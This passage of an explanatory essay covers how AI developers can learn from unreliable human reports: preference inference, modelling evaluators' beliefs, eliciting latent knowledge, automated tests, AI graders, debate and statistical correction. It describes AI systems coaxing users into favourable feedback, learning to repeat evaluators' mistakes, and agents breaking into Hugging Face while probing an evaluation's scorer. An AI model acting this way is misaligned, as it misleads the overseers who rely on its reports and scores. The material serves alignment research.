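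They also argue that the last two accounts are simpler than the sensible one. Those accounts need only describe what she does, while the sensible one must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include all such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture that depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, and it is much easier to dispute than the point about minus signs.

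Asking a person which of her choices were mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is more behaviour for the system to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

People nevertheless interpret each other's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions include a view of what counts as acting sensibly.

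The weakest useful assumption is probably that people serve their own goals better than someone who was trying to fail would. That rules out the woman who wants more pain. Most learning methods, such as the Bradley–Terry model, make the much stronger assumption that people's mistakes are random and become rarer as more is at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is too strong, since many mistakes are systematic. For example, if a man puts off the dentist every week, a system that assumed his mistakes were random would conclude that he likes having toothache.

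Developers can also assume a particular bias and estimate its strength. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for short-sighted planning and for giving too much weight to the present, while also inferring people's preferences. This works if the assumed biases are the ones people have.

Assuming that a higher pain score always means more pain rules out the possibility that higher scores mean less pain, but it doesn't rule out a change in how the person uses the scale.

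### Choices as clues

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes this kind of inference part of the system's task. A person and a robot play a game and receive the same score, but only the person knows what earns points. They therefore score higher if the robot learns what she wants and she acts in ways that show it.

In this game, praise is evidence about the score, not the robot's reward. The robot would gain nothing by coaxing the woman into saying "well done", provided its model of her led it to disregard coaxed praise as evidence. If the model led it to take all praise at face value, the robot would be wrong about the score and might coax her anyway.

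Reward-rational choice, a 2020 framework by Hong Jun Jeon and colleagues, provides a model of the person for many kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where

P(she chooses an option) is proportional to e^(β × value of the option)

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, the model is the Bradley–Terry model. The options can be two clips of a robot, all the things she could have said, or the states she could have left a room in before the robot arrived. For example, an unopened box of strong painkillers in her cupboard is some evidence that she would rather not take them.

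For example, an assistant might consider it equally likely that she cares most about relief or about staying alert. A strong tablet is worth two points more to her than a mild one if she cares most about relief, and two points less if she cares most about alertness. She takes the mild one. With β = 1, the probability that she cares most about alertness rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 0.1, her choices are nearly random, so the probability rises only to 55%.

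Both frameworks can go wrong when she believes something false. If a pharmacist has wrongly told her that the strong tablet is addictive, she may take the mild one even though relief matters most to her. The assistant would then be 88% sure of something false about her priorities.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré address this problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a general theory that grew out of the work on hidden installation errors. They interpret a person's feedback as a judgment of what she thinks happened. In a well-known early experiment, people praised a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If a system accounts for this mistaken belief, it can learn from their praise that grasping is good.

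The theory describes what the AI system did as a list of features, each present to some degree. The evaluator gives each feature a weight according to how much she likes it. Each weight is multiplied by how strongly she *believes* the feature is present, and her score is the sum of the results. If developers know what she believed, they can work out her weights from her scores and then apply those weights to the features that were actually present.

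One of Lang and Forré's examples involves code with a security flaw, and invented scores show how it works. A reviewer scores two programs:

| What the program is like | What the reviewer believes | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| It works but has a hidden flaw | It works | 4 |
| It works but has an obvious flaw | It works and has a flaw | −6 |

The system learns from her first score that a working program is worth 4 to her, and from her second that a flaw is worth −10. Because the first program has a hidden flaw, it is worth 4 − 10 = −6 by her standards, even though she gave it a 4. The system can learn this without her ever discovering the flaw.

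Without the second program, the system could learn nothing from her scores about how she values flaws. A weight of +10 on flaws would fit the scores as well as −10, and a system that adopted it would put flaws in on purpose. Lang and Forré prove that such ambiguity disappears whenever every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has at some time believed she saw. In practice, she needs to notice each kind of problem at least occasionally. If she notices some damage to her liver, the system can learn how bad she thinks it is and apply this to damage she overlooks. If she has no idea that liver damage is possible, the system can't learn from a model of her beliefs how much she would mind it.

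The method requires developers to know which features matter to the evaluator and how strongly she believed each one was present every time she gave a score. Her scores must also be weighted sums of those beliefs. The method is worthwhile only if her beliefs are easier to find out than her values. Lang and Forré admit that a model with "goodness" as its single feature always fits, but nobody could specify that model without already knowing what she wants.

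Lang and Forré therefore show that developers can use a substitute model, provided it can express everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They ran no experiments, but they suggest building the substitute from a large AI model, whose internal patterns would stand in for the real features. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, developers could instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. An instruction may change what a model writes without changing the internal patterns the method relies on.

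### Checking the reporters

A cruder approach is to work out which evaluators to trust. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers a system that gets feedback from several evaluators, most of whom may be flattering it. The paper models each evaluator's feedback as the sum of the true reward, the evaluator's bias and random noise.

All evaluators start with equal weight. From time to time the system makes a check that doesn't depend on them, such as whether it has broken a safety rule, and updates each evaluator's weight:

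new weight = old weight × e^(−η × gap between her feedback and the check)

Here η controls how fast trust changes. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1, and its reward is the weighted average of the feedback. The checks are too rare to train on, so the system uses them only to judge the evaluators.

In one test, an agent moved around a grid with a goal worth 20 points, lava worth −50 and a patch of "candy" worth −0.1. Four-fifths of the simulated evaluators were flatterers, who reported the candy as +10 and the lava as −1. A check after the agent stepped into the lava showed −50, so each flatterer was off by 49. With η = 0.5, one such check cuts a flatterer's weight by a factor of about 40 billion relative to that of an evaluator who reported −50. The agent then learned to avoid the trap, while agents that used the mean or median of the feedback went for the candy.

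The method also worked on a simulated hopping robot when 80% of evaluators penalised it for moving forward. In a third test, the agent chose repeatedly among ten options. Dawid and Skene's method, which rates annotators by how well they agree with each other, did best when 20% of evaluators were biased but failed when 60% were. Ghasemi and Crowley's method still worked at 80% but failed at 100%, when no evaluator was honest.

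These results assume that honest evaluators match the checks better than biased ones do, and the main guarantee also assumes that the checks equal the true reward on average. Under those conditions, Ghasemi and Crowley prove that evaluators lose their influence if their bias is more than twice the typical error of a check. If checks on a 10-point scale are typically off by one point, the theorem doesn't rule out a lasting bias of up to two points, which is enough to reverse many decisions.

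The grid test favoured the method because the evaluators who lied about candy also lied about lava. If they had been honest about lava, the checks would have found nothing wrong and the agent would have gone for the candy. Real flatterers may well misreport some things and not others. For example, a person who enjoys hearing that her theory of headaches is right can still report accurately that a program crashed.

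The method wouldn't help with the hidden installation failures either, because all the users overlook them and there is no better group to trust. It can't help with pain reports that only one person can give. It also discards biased evaluators whose feedback might be useful after a correction.

### Predicting the report instead of the truth

An AI system can itself report what happened. It may have read every file on a computer and be able to detect whether an installation worked when the user can't. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how developers could train such a system to give people the information it has.

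The obvious approach, rewarding the system when its answers match people's reports, can teach it to predict what people would say. With action B, 40% of installations fail and users report 30% of those failures as successes, so they are wrong about 12% of all installations. A system that always answered correctly would match their reports 88% of the time, while one that predicted the reports could match them every time and would get a higher reward.

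Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask the questions. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is what the system considers most likely. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. They show that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system capable enough to get the highest possible reward in any circumstances will say what the evaluator would believe. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because no system can learn to imitate them.

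Training only on cases where people are right can't distinguish a system that answers honestly from one that predicts what people would report. If developers removed every hidden installation failure from the data, both systems' answers would match all the labels. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if an engineer labelled every training example perfectly, the system might have learned to predict what the engineer would say. The difference would show only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

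This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training *may* produce a system that predicts the evaluator, if training doesn't favour any of the systems that perform equally well on the training examples. But real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and it is an open question whether they favour honest systems. The result also applies only to methods that evaluate a system by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers look for ways to examine a system's internal workings and use what they find as feedback.

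### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating facts from reports in the training data of the Scientist AI Predictor, a system that assigns probabilities to statements. Before training, a program would label direct measurements, outputs of computations and proved theorems as facts. It would label almost everything else as a *communication act*, meaning a record that someone said something.

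A user's message would become "User 214 said on 3 March that the installation worked." That record is true even if the installation failed. "The installation worked" becomes a separate statement, and the data don't show whether it is true. The system has to consider it as a possible explanation of what the user said, and therefore assign it a probability.

After training, developers could ask the Predictor whether a user will report success or whether B will succeed. If the data show how often users overlook failures, the Predictor should assign a probability of 0.72 to the report and 0.60 to the success itself. Training a system only to match reports does not reward it for distinguishing the two probabilities.

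But "the installation worked" might still come to represent what users tend to say rather than whether the installation worked. Bengio and colleagues expect it to represent the real fact, because that fact explains many records at once. A successful installation explains a user's message, a program that runs the next day and the absence of complaints to the help desk. They make a similar point with a Flat Earth Society web page's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor would record that the society made the claim, but would probably give the claim itself a tiny probability because it conflicts with most other data. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers will have to test this expectation, especially in subjects with few directly observed facts.

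The proposal would also remove the incentive for a system to influence its reporters. An assistant trained on pain scores can increase its reward by coaxing the woman to type a lower number. The Predictor would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. Developers who build an assistant that acts on the Predictor's answers would still have to make that assistant safe separately.

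The paper gives requirements for the sorting program but includes neither a finished version nor a trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a system could have beliefs that it can't express in words. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to systems like Scientist AI, and Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because the impossibility result assumes indifferent training, while the Predictor's training is supposed to favour compact explanations. The problem would return, though, if those explanations turned out to be about what people say.

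This approach is better suited to facts than to values. Bengio and colleagues say that "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is a valid statement for the Predictor to judge, but "Red is the best color" isn't. To estimate whether Yoshua prefers red, the Predictor would have to separate what he wants from his mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann's system had to.

### When the reporter model is wrong

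A wrong correction can be worse than none. Suppose B's true success rate is 0.60, and developers assume that users overlook 30% of its failures when they really overlook only 10%. The reported success rate is then 0.64, and the correction changes it to 0.49, which is further from the true rate. In this example, correcting for 30% increases the error whenever users overlook less than about 18% of failures.

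The damage grows when a system can choose among many actions. Suppose action C works only half the time, but users overlook 60% of its failures and so report success 80% of the time. If the developers apply the 30% rate they measured for B, they will estimate C's success rate as 0.71 and choose it over A. A correction removes only the errors that developers know about, and a system that searches for the highest corrected score will tend to find actions whose reports contain other errors.

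Bengio and colleagues' Predictor would have some protection because it is meant to consider many explanations at once. If it started with the three possibilities for B in the table above, equally weighted, it would estimate the success rate at about 0.61, and that estimate would stay uncertain however many reports it received. The uncertainty would be useful because it would give developers a reason to inspect some computers. Documentation showing that B hides error messages could also help the Predictor estimate how many failures users overlook.

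But the Predictor could be confidently wrong if none of the explanations it considered allowed an installation to fail without an error message. It would treat every reported success as real and become more certain of 0.72 with each new report. Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider a correct model of the world among its possibilities. They think this is reasonable because the system can consider any model that someone could write as a computer program. They also require the data to become informative enough to pick out the right model. That's harder to achieve for pain, since nobody can inspect a person's pain to find out how she uses her scale. The Predictor would still be honest in their sense if it was wrong, as long as it gave its best estimate without trying to influence anyone.

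As a system trained to match users' reports comes to understand those users better, it can repeat their mistakes more accurately. Developers can test for this with installations that users reported as successful but an inspector found had failed. A system that predicts users will say that these installations worked, instead of reporting the failures as an honest system would. Passing the test doesn't prove that a system is honest, because it may have learned to predict the inspector, who will also miss some failures.

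## Alternatives to human reports

Developers who doubt their users' reports can use a signal that doesn't depend on what users say, such as program tests, heart-rate readings, click counts or another AI system's verdict. They can also keep human judges and give them help. Each of these options has its own errors, and developers need to know whether those errors matter more for what they want to measure than the errors in the reports.

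### Automated checks

Software tests are small programs that run a piece of code and compare what it does with a specification that somebody wrote in advance. They would suit action B because users often overlook its failed installations, whereas a script could check for them by opening the new software and trying one calculation.

The best-studied tests of this kind come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an AI model a description of a real bug in an open-source Python project. The model must change the code so that the tests for the bug pass and no other test breaks. In 2024, engineers screened 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they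 found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The tests in 35.5% of the audited problems were too narrow. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug description, so good fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since the problems a strong model fails are more likely to be flawed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share of flawed problems would be about 16%. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the human fix or details of the description for some problems, and passing the tests doesn't show whether a model worked out a fix or remembered it.

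OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The figures needn't conflict, because a task with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes is broken but still solvable.

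By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks these models passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes probably came from weak tests, and others from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

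A capable agent may also target the checker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the break-in for the research groups METR and Redwood. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed more interested in understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked than in stealing the answers.

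Proof checkers such as Lean are the most dependable automated checks. Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they intended. A person still has to read the statement and report whether it matches the intended theorem.

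### Instruments

Silver and Sutton's health assistant would learn from heart rate and hours of sleep. These are physical measurements, so the woman with headaches can't raise or lower them out of politeness. They are excellent if the target is her heart rate, but if it is her pain, they are useful only to the extent that they correlate with it.

Heart rate is a poor substitute for reports of pain. In 2006, Catherine Marco and colleagues studied more than 1,000 emergency patients with painful conditions such as fractures, burns and kidney stones, and found no clinically useful link between their pain scores and their heart rate, blood pressure or breathing rate. Heart rate also rises with fear, fever and exertion, so an AI assistant rewarded for lowering it could do well by keeping its user inactive.

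Research on tired athletes gives a better idea of which measure to trust, because coaches know how hard the athletes have been training, and researchers can check both self-reports and objective measures against that. Anna Saw, Luana Main and Paul Gastin reviewed 56 such studies in 2016. Athletes' ratings of how they felt generally didn't correlate with objective measures such as heart rate and hormone levels, but the ratings followed changes in training load more sensitively and consistently.

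Sleep trackers err more predictably. In 2021 Evan Chinoy and colleagues tested seven consumer devices on 34 healthy young adults in a laboratory while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The devices correctly identified at least 93% of the time people spent asleep, but only 18–54% of the time they spent awake in bed. Trackers rely heavily on stillness, so they can mistake someone lying still but awake for someone asleep.

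This error matters most for the people who sleep worst. Suppose a tracker recognises 95% of sleep and 40% of wakefulness. It would show 7.25 hours of sleep for a night with seven hours asleep and one awake, and 6.55 hours for a night with five asleep and three awake. The tracker would therefore show a difference of only 42 minutes when the real difference was two hours. An assistant rewarded for tracked sleep could also earn a fairly high reward by telling an insomniac to lie still.

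### Behaviour

Clicks, viewing time and return visits are records of what people do, and developers can collect millions of them without asking anyone a question. They are a fairly good measure of what catches people's attention. Companies often treat them as a measure of what people want, and several experiments have compared the two.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for each user based on predicted engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets in a mixed order, without knowing which list a tweet came from.

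The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the site for longer, but users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap among young adults who arranged a news feed to suit themselves. Their feeds resembled the feed that would maximise engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Milli and colleagues found signs that a feed they built from users' ratings would show people only opinions they share, but the young adults' feeds contained about as much from the other side as the engagement feed did.

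These studies show that clicks and stated wishes differ. They don't establish that clicks misrepresent what people want, because people may be embarrassed to admit what they enjoy. That objection is weaker against Milli and colleagues' findings about emotion, because readers said the algorithm's tweets made them angrier and more anxious, and few people go to a website to feel anxious.

Asking people what they want doesn't always produce a better feed either. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds built from interviews about users' wishes. Users preferred the interview-based feed 40% of the time and the standard one 38% of the time, though more of them felt strongly about it in one direction or the other. Users in an interview are predicting what they will like, whereas Milli and colleagues' users were rating tweets in front of them.

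Return visits are also a flawed measure because people can want something more and more without liking it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) raises this possibility for AI companions that share invented secrets and feelings. Such companions may appeal to users at first and harm their wellbeing later. Even without this problem, frequent use of the headache assistant would be ambiguous. A user who opens it five times a day may be getting a lot of help, or may have a headache all day.

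### Judgements by other models

An AI grader is a model that scores another system's outputs. It costs little to run and is not affected by fatigue. It learns what counts as a good answer from human writing and, usually, human labels, so its scores still depend on those sources.

A grader can look better than people simply because of how developers score it. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from a dataset of Reddit comments labelled with emotions. Five people labelled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and the official label became "approval", which only two of them had chosen. A model trained on the official labels matched those labels better than 87% of the annotators did. The model had learned how the researchers combined the annotators' answers, and nobody had asked the commenter what they felt.

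Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied models that rate school teaching. After allowing for errors in the human labels, he found that models that looked "super-human" by the usual measures relied on accidental patterns and shared racial biases with the human raters. He estimated that adding one family of models would make the ratings worse, while adding another could cut the cost of human rating by 80% on some tasks and reduce bias.

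Could a model do without human labels altogether? Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to school maths problems as true or false. ICM gives a set of labels the score

score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

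To compute predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn, uses a pretrained language model to estimate its probability given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Predictability is high when the labels follow one pattern that the model can detect, such as "true means the arithmetic is right". It would also be high if every label were "true", so the second term subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

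The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also keeps some that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

Models trained on ICM's labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at marking maths and spotting popular misconceptions. They guessed the sex of a blog's author correctly about 80% of the time, against 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used the method to build a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. A separate reward model produced the scores, so they don't show that the assistant served people better.

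ICM failed where Wen and colleagues expected it to. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and ICM predicted this person's choices no better than chance, because nothing in a language model's training could reveal the preference. Training can't reveal the woman's pain at four o'clock either. It may teach a model a great deal about headaches, but the model can't determine how much hers hurts by checking whether its own answers are consistent.

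Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the paper, later took part in two studies that weaken its claims. In the first, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed a model a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between an unprompted model and one shown many correct labels, apparently because the examples clarified the task. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels worked better than the simple methods.

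Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM on two datasets, even with the original code and settings. On one, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. On the misconceptions dataset, they found that the rule for contradictions leaked the correct labels by using them to decide which answers had to match. A model that recognised one false answer could therefore get several others right without judging them.

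The second study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026), looked for conditions under which such methods fail. It asked models whether politicians' and commentators' statements were factually correct. All but one type of method produced labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, because politics was the most obvious pattern in the data. The methods were also about as confident about political values, which have no right answer, as about arithmetic.

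Canavan and colleagues tested methods similar to ICM that use less compute. ICM itself might do better, but their main worry still applies. Developers need these methods most when they have no correct labels to compare with, and then labels that consistently track the wrong property will look like a success.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends the general approach but calls the full process "semi-supervised", because the pretrained model brings in what it learned from human text. Human statements still supply the standard indirectly. A false belief that most writers share could easily be the most coherent pattern.

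### Debate and critique

Another option is to help people judge answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The person's verdict still serves as the ground truth, but they hear the best objection to each answer before deciding. Proponents hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest test of debate with human judges, which had 507 participants. The questions were about little-known technology, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever formed a commercial market. Carro and colleagues arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in short turns. For comparison, other judges talked to a single AI adviser that argued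 for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate and both gains from voting were statistically significant. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found the same pattern. Accuracy rose by 6.9% after debate and fell by 1.3% after consultation with a single adviser.

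The new result is still modest. In the debate group, 38 of 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did after it. With so few people, judges who were still guessing could have reached 57.6% by luck, since guessing gets 50% on average. The debate group also started ten points behind the adviser group, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point gap between them at the end could be chance. The voting figures come from regrouping judges in the debate conditions, not from a new experiment.

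The judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Developers could keep these judges' verdicts and send the other questions to an expert.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model removed much of the benefit. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5% and hardly changed that of most other models. This matters for proposals such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which a model judges debates to produce training rewards. That paper also cites a comparison in which every oversight method, including debate, worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

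Critique needs only one assistant, which points out possible faults in an answer. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to design help for judges who know that an AI is right most of the time, because they have a decent reason to accept its answer without looking further.

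Both methods work on questions that evidence can settle. Two systems could usefully debate whether the woman's desk lamp causes her headaches, but not how much her head hurts.

### The regress argument

A sceptic might say that none of these alternatives really replaces human reports, for the following reason:

1. A substitute is worth using only if someone has shown that it tracks the target.
2. The only way to show this is to compare it with what people report.
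3. So no substitute can be more trustworthy than reports, and where the two disagree, the report should win.

A good deal of evidence supports the second premise. Engineers' judgements exposed the faulty software tests. Researchers found problems with Twitter's algorithm by surveying its users. In Wen and colleagues' test, ICM beat training on human labels at choosing the better of two chatbot answers, but a majority vote among four people determined which choice counted as correct.

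The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. The earliest thermometers had no numbered scale. People trusted them because the liquid rose when they were put in something that felt warmer, so sensation was the original standard.

Anyone can discover that sensation is sometimes wrong. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, though it can't be both. A thermometer gives a single reading, and it agrees with sensation in most ordinary cases, so people had a reason to trust it over their hands in this one. They chose the thermometer because it mostly matched their reports, then used it to correct some of those reports.

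Chang describes a harder problem that came next. Building an accurate thermometer requires knowing how a liquid expands as the temperature rises, but finding that out by experiment requires an accurate thermometer. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could differ by several degrees in between, and no one could check which was right. Developers who need a reporter model face the same problem, because to learn how a person's scores depend on her pain, they would already have to know how much pain she is in.

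In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air. He could therefore reject the mercury thermometers for that range without knowing any true temperature.

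Regnault's test resembles ICM's search for labels that fit together, and it has the same weakness, since thermometers could all agree and all be wrong. Temperature measurements eventually became better justified because physics connected temperature to melting, boiling, the pressure of gases and the work an engine can do. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Each standard starts out relying on an earlier one, and the results then give scientists grounds to improve on it.

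### A thermometer for pain

People can use a thermometer to check their judgments of water temperature, but not to show that they are wrong about how the water feels. The same basin can really feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, and a woman who feels cold in a room at 22°C isn't mistaken about feeling cold. Developers have several instruments for checking users' reports of whether software works, but when they study pain, they want to measure the sensation itself.

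The closest thing to an objective measure of pain is a pattern of brain activity that Tor Wager and colleagues published in 2013. They scanned volunteers' brains while applying heat to their arms, then trained a statistical model on the images. The model distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 93% accuracy, and its response weakened when volunteers received a strong painkiller. However, the researchers relied on the volunteers' ratings to determine which heat was painful. The pattern may also be a poor measure of migraine pain, since it was learned from heat applied to the arm.

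A much better version of such an instrument could reasonably correct a single report, such as the 8 she enters when her thumb slips. It could also help detect a change in how she uses the scale. If her scores halve by June but her scanner readings, her sleep and the number of days she misses work stay the same, the most likely explanation is that she now gives lower numbers for the same pain.

Readings from an instrument that measures pain couldn't, in general, override a person's sincere reports. If the instrument showed agony every day while she sincerely said she felt fine, she would have strong evidence against it, because agreement with sincere reports is what made it a measure of pain. Physicists could stop relying on sensation to measure temperature because temperature has many effects that don't depend on how it feels to anyone. Pain has some such effects, such as lost sleep and flinching,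 but each has other causes and can be absent when someone is in pain.

Researchers can also use one kind of pain report to correct another, as the colonoscopy research used minute-by-minute ratings to correct what patients remembered. This is a small example of Chang's iteration, in which a more carefully collected kind of report becomes the standard for another.

Reports of satisfaction are harder to correct than reports of temperature. Boiling water provides a fixed point for temperature, but there is no state in which everyone is known to be equally satisfied. Satisfaction is also partly a judgement the person makes, so her sincere statement helps settle whether she is satisfied. If she says she is satisfied with the assistant and deletes it the next day, developers have a reason to ask her again, but not to record that she was dissatisfied.

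### Using a cheap signal and a careful one together

Developers can usually use more than one signal. Suppose an AI grader reads 10,000 conversations with a support assistant and marks the user's problem as solved in 80% of them. The developers pick 200 of the conversations at random, phone the users a week later, and ask each to try the fix again during the call. Of these users, 67% report that the problem is solved, whereas the grader had marked 79% of the same 200 conversations as solved.

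On the random sample, the grader was too generous by 0.79 − 0.67 = 0.12. The developers can subtract that from its average over all the conversations:

0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68

This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. In general,

estimate = cheap average over all cases + average of (careful − cheap) over the sample

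The first term is very precise because it covers 10,000 cases, but it is biased. The second term removes the bias, because the average gap between the two signals is expected to be the same in a random sample as in the full set. This works even if the grader is inaccurate and nobody knows why it errs.

The developers could have reported the plain 67% and ignored the grader. The correction moves the figure up to 68% because the grader's average for the sample was one point below its average for everything, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more failures than usual. The larger benefit is precision, which depends on how well the grader and the users agree case by case. All three rows below fit averages of 0.79 and 0.67 on the sample:

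| Grader says solved, user says not | User says solved, grader says not | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 34 | 10 | 0.032 |
| 44 | 20 | 0.039 |

An estimate from the users' reports alone would have a standard error of 0.033. In the first row, the grader improves the estimate about as much as 200 extra phone calls would. In the last row, its errors are so inconsistent that using it makes the estimate worse. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the grader's scores by a weight that is calculated from the sample and shrinks towards zero if the grader is uninformative.

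The method treats the careful reports as correct. Suppose only 60% of the problems are solved, because some users don't notice that a fault remains. The estimate of 0.68 would be eight percentage points too high, and its 95% confidence interval in the best row of the table, from about 0.63 to 0.73, would exclude the true value. If an engineer can inspect the computer, her inspection should be the careful signal. For pain, the best available signal is probably a score that the user enters at the time, on a plain form.

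The cases must also be random. Suppose half the conversations are about easy problems, where the grader overstates success by 2 points, and half are about hard ones, where it overstates success by 22. The average gap is 12 points. If only people with easy problems answer the phone, the developers will subtract 0.02 and arrive at 0.78 instead of 0.68. They won't necessarily notice the mistake from the grader's average for the sample, since the grader may give both kinds of problem similar scores. Developers can phone more people with hard problems and correct for it by giving each of those answers less weight. They can't correct for people who never answer, because they don't know how large the grader's error was on those conversations.

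The corrected figure is an average over many conversations, so it can't serve as the reward for any one of them. It is better suited to comparing two versions of an assistant. Each version needs its own random sample, because training against the grader tends to widen the gap between the grader's scores and users' reports. With 200 calls per version and the best agreement in the table, developers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points. To detect smaller differences, they would need more calls or a grader that agrees with users more often.
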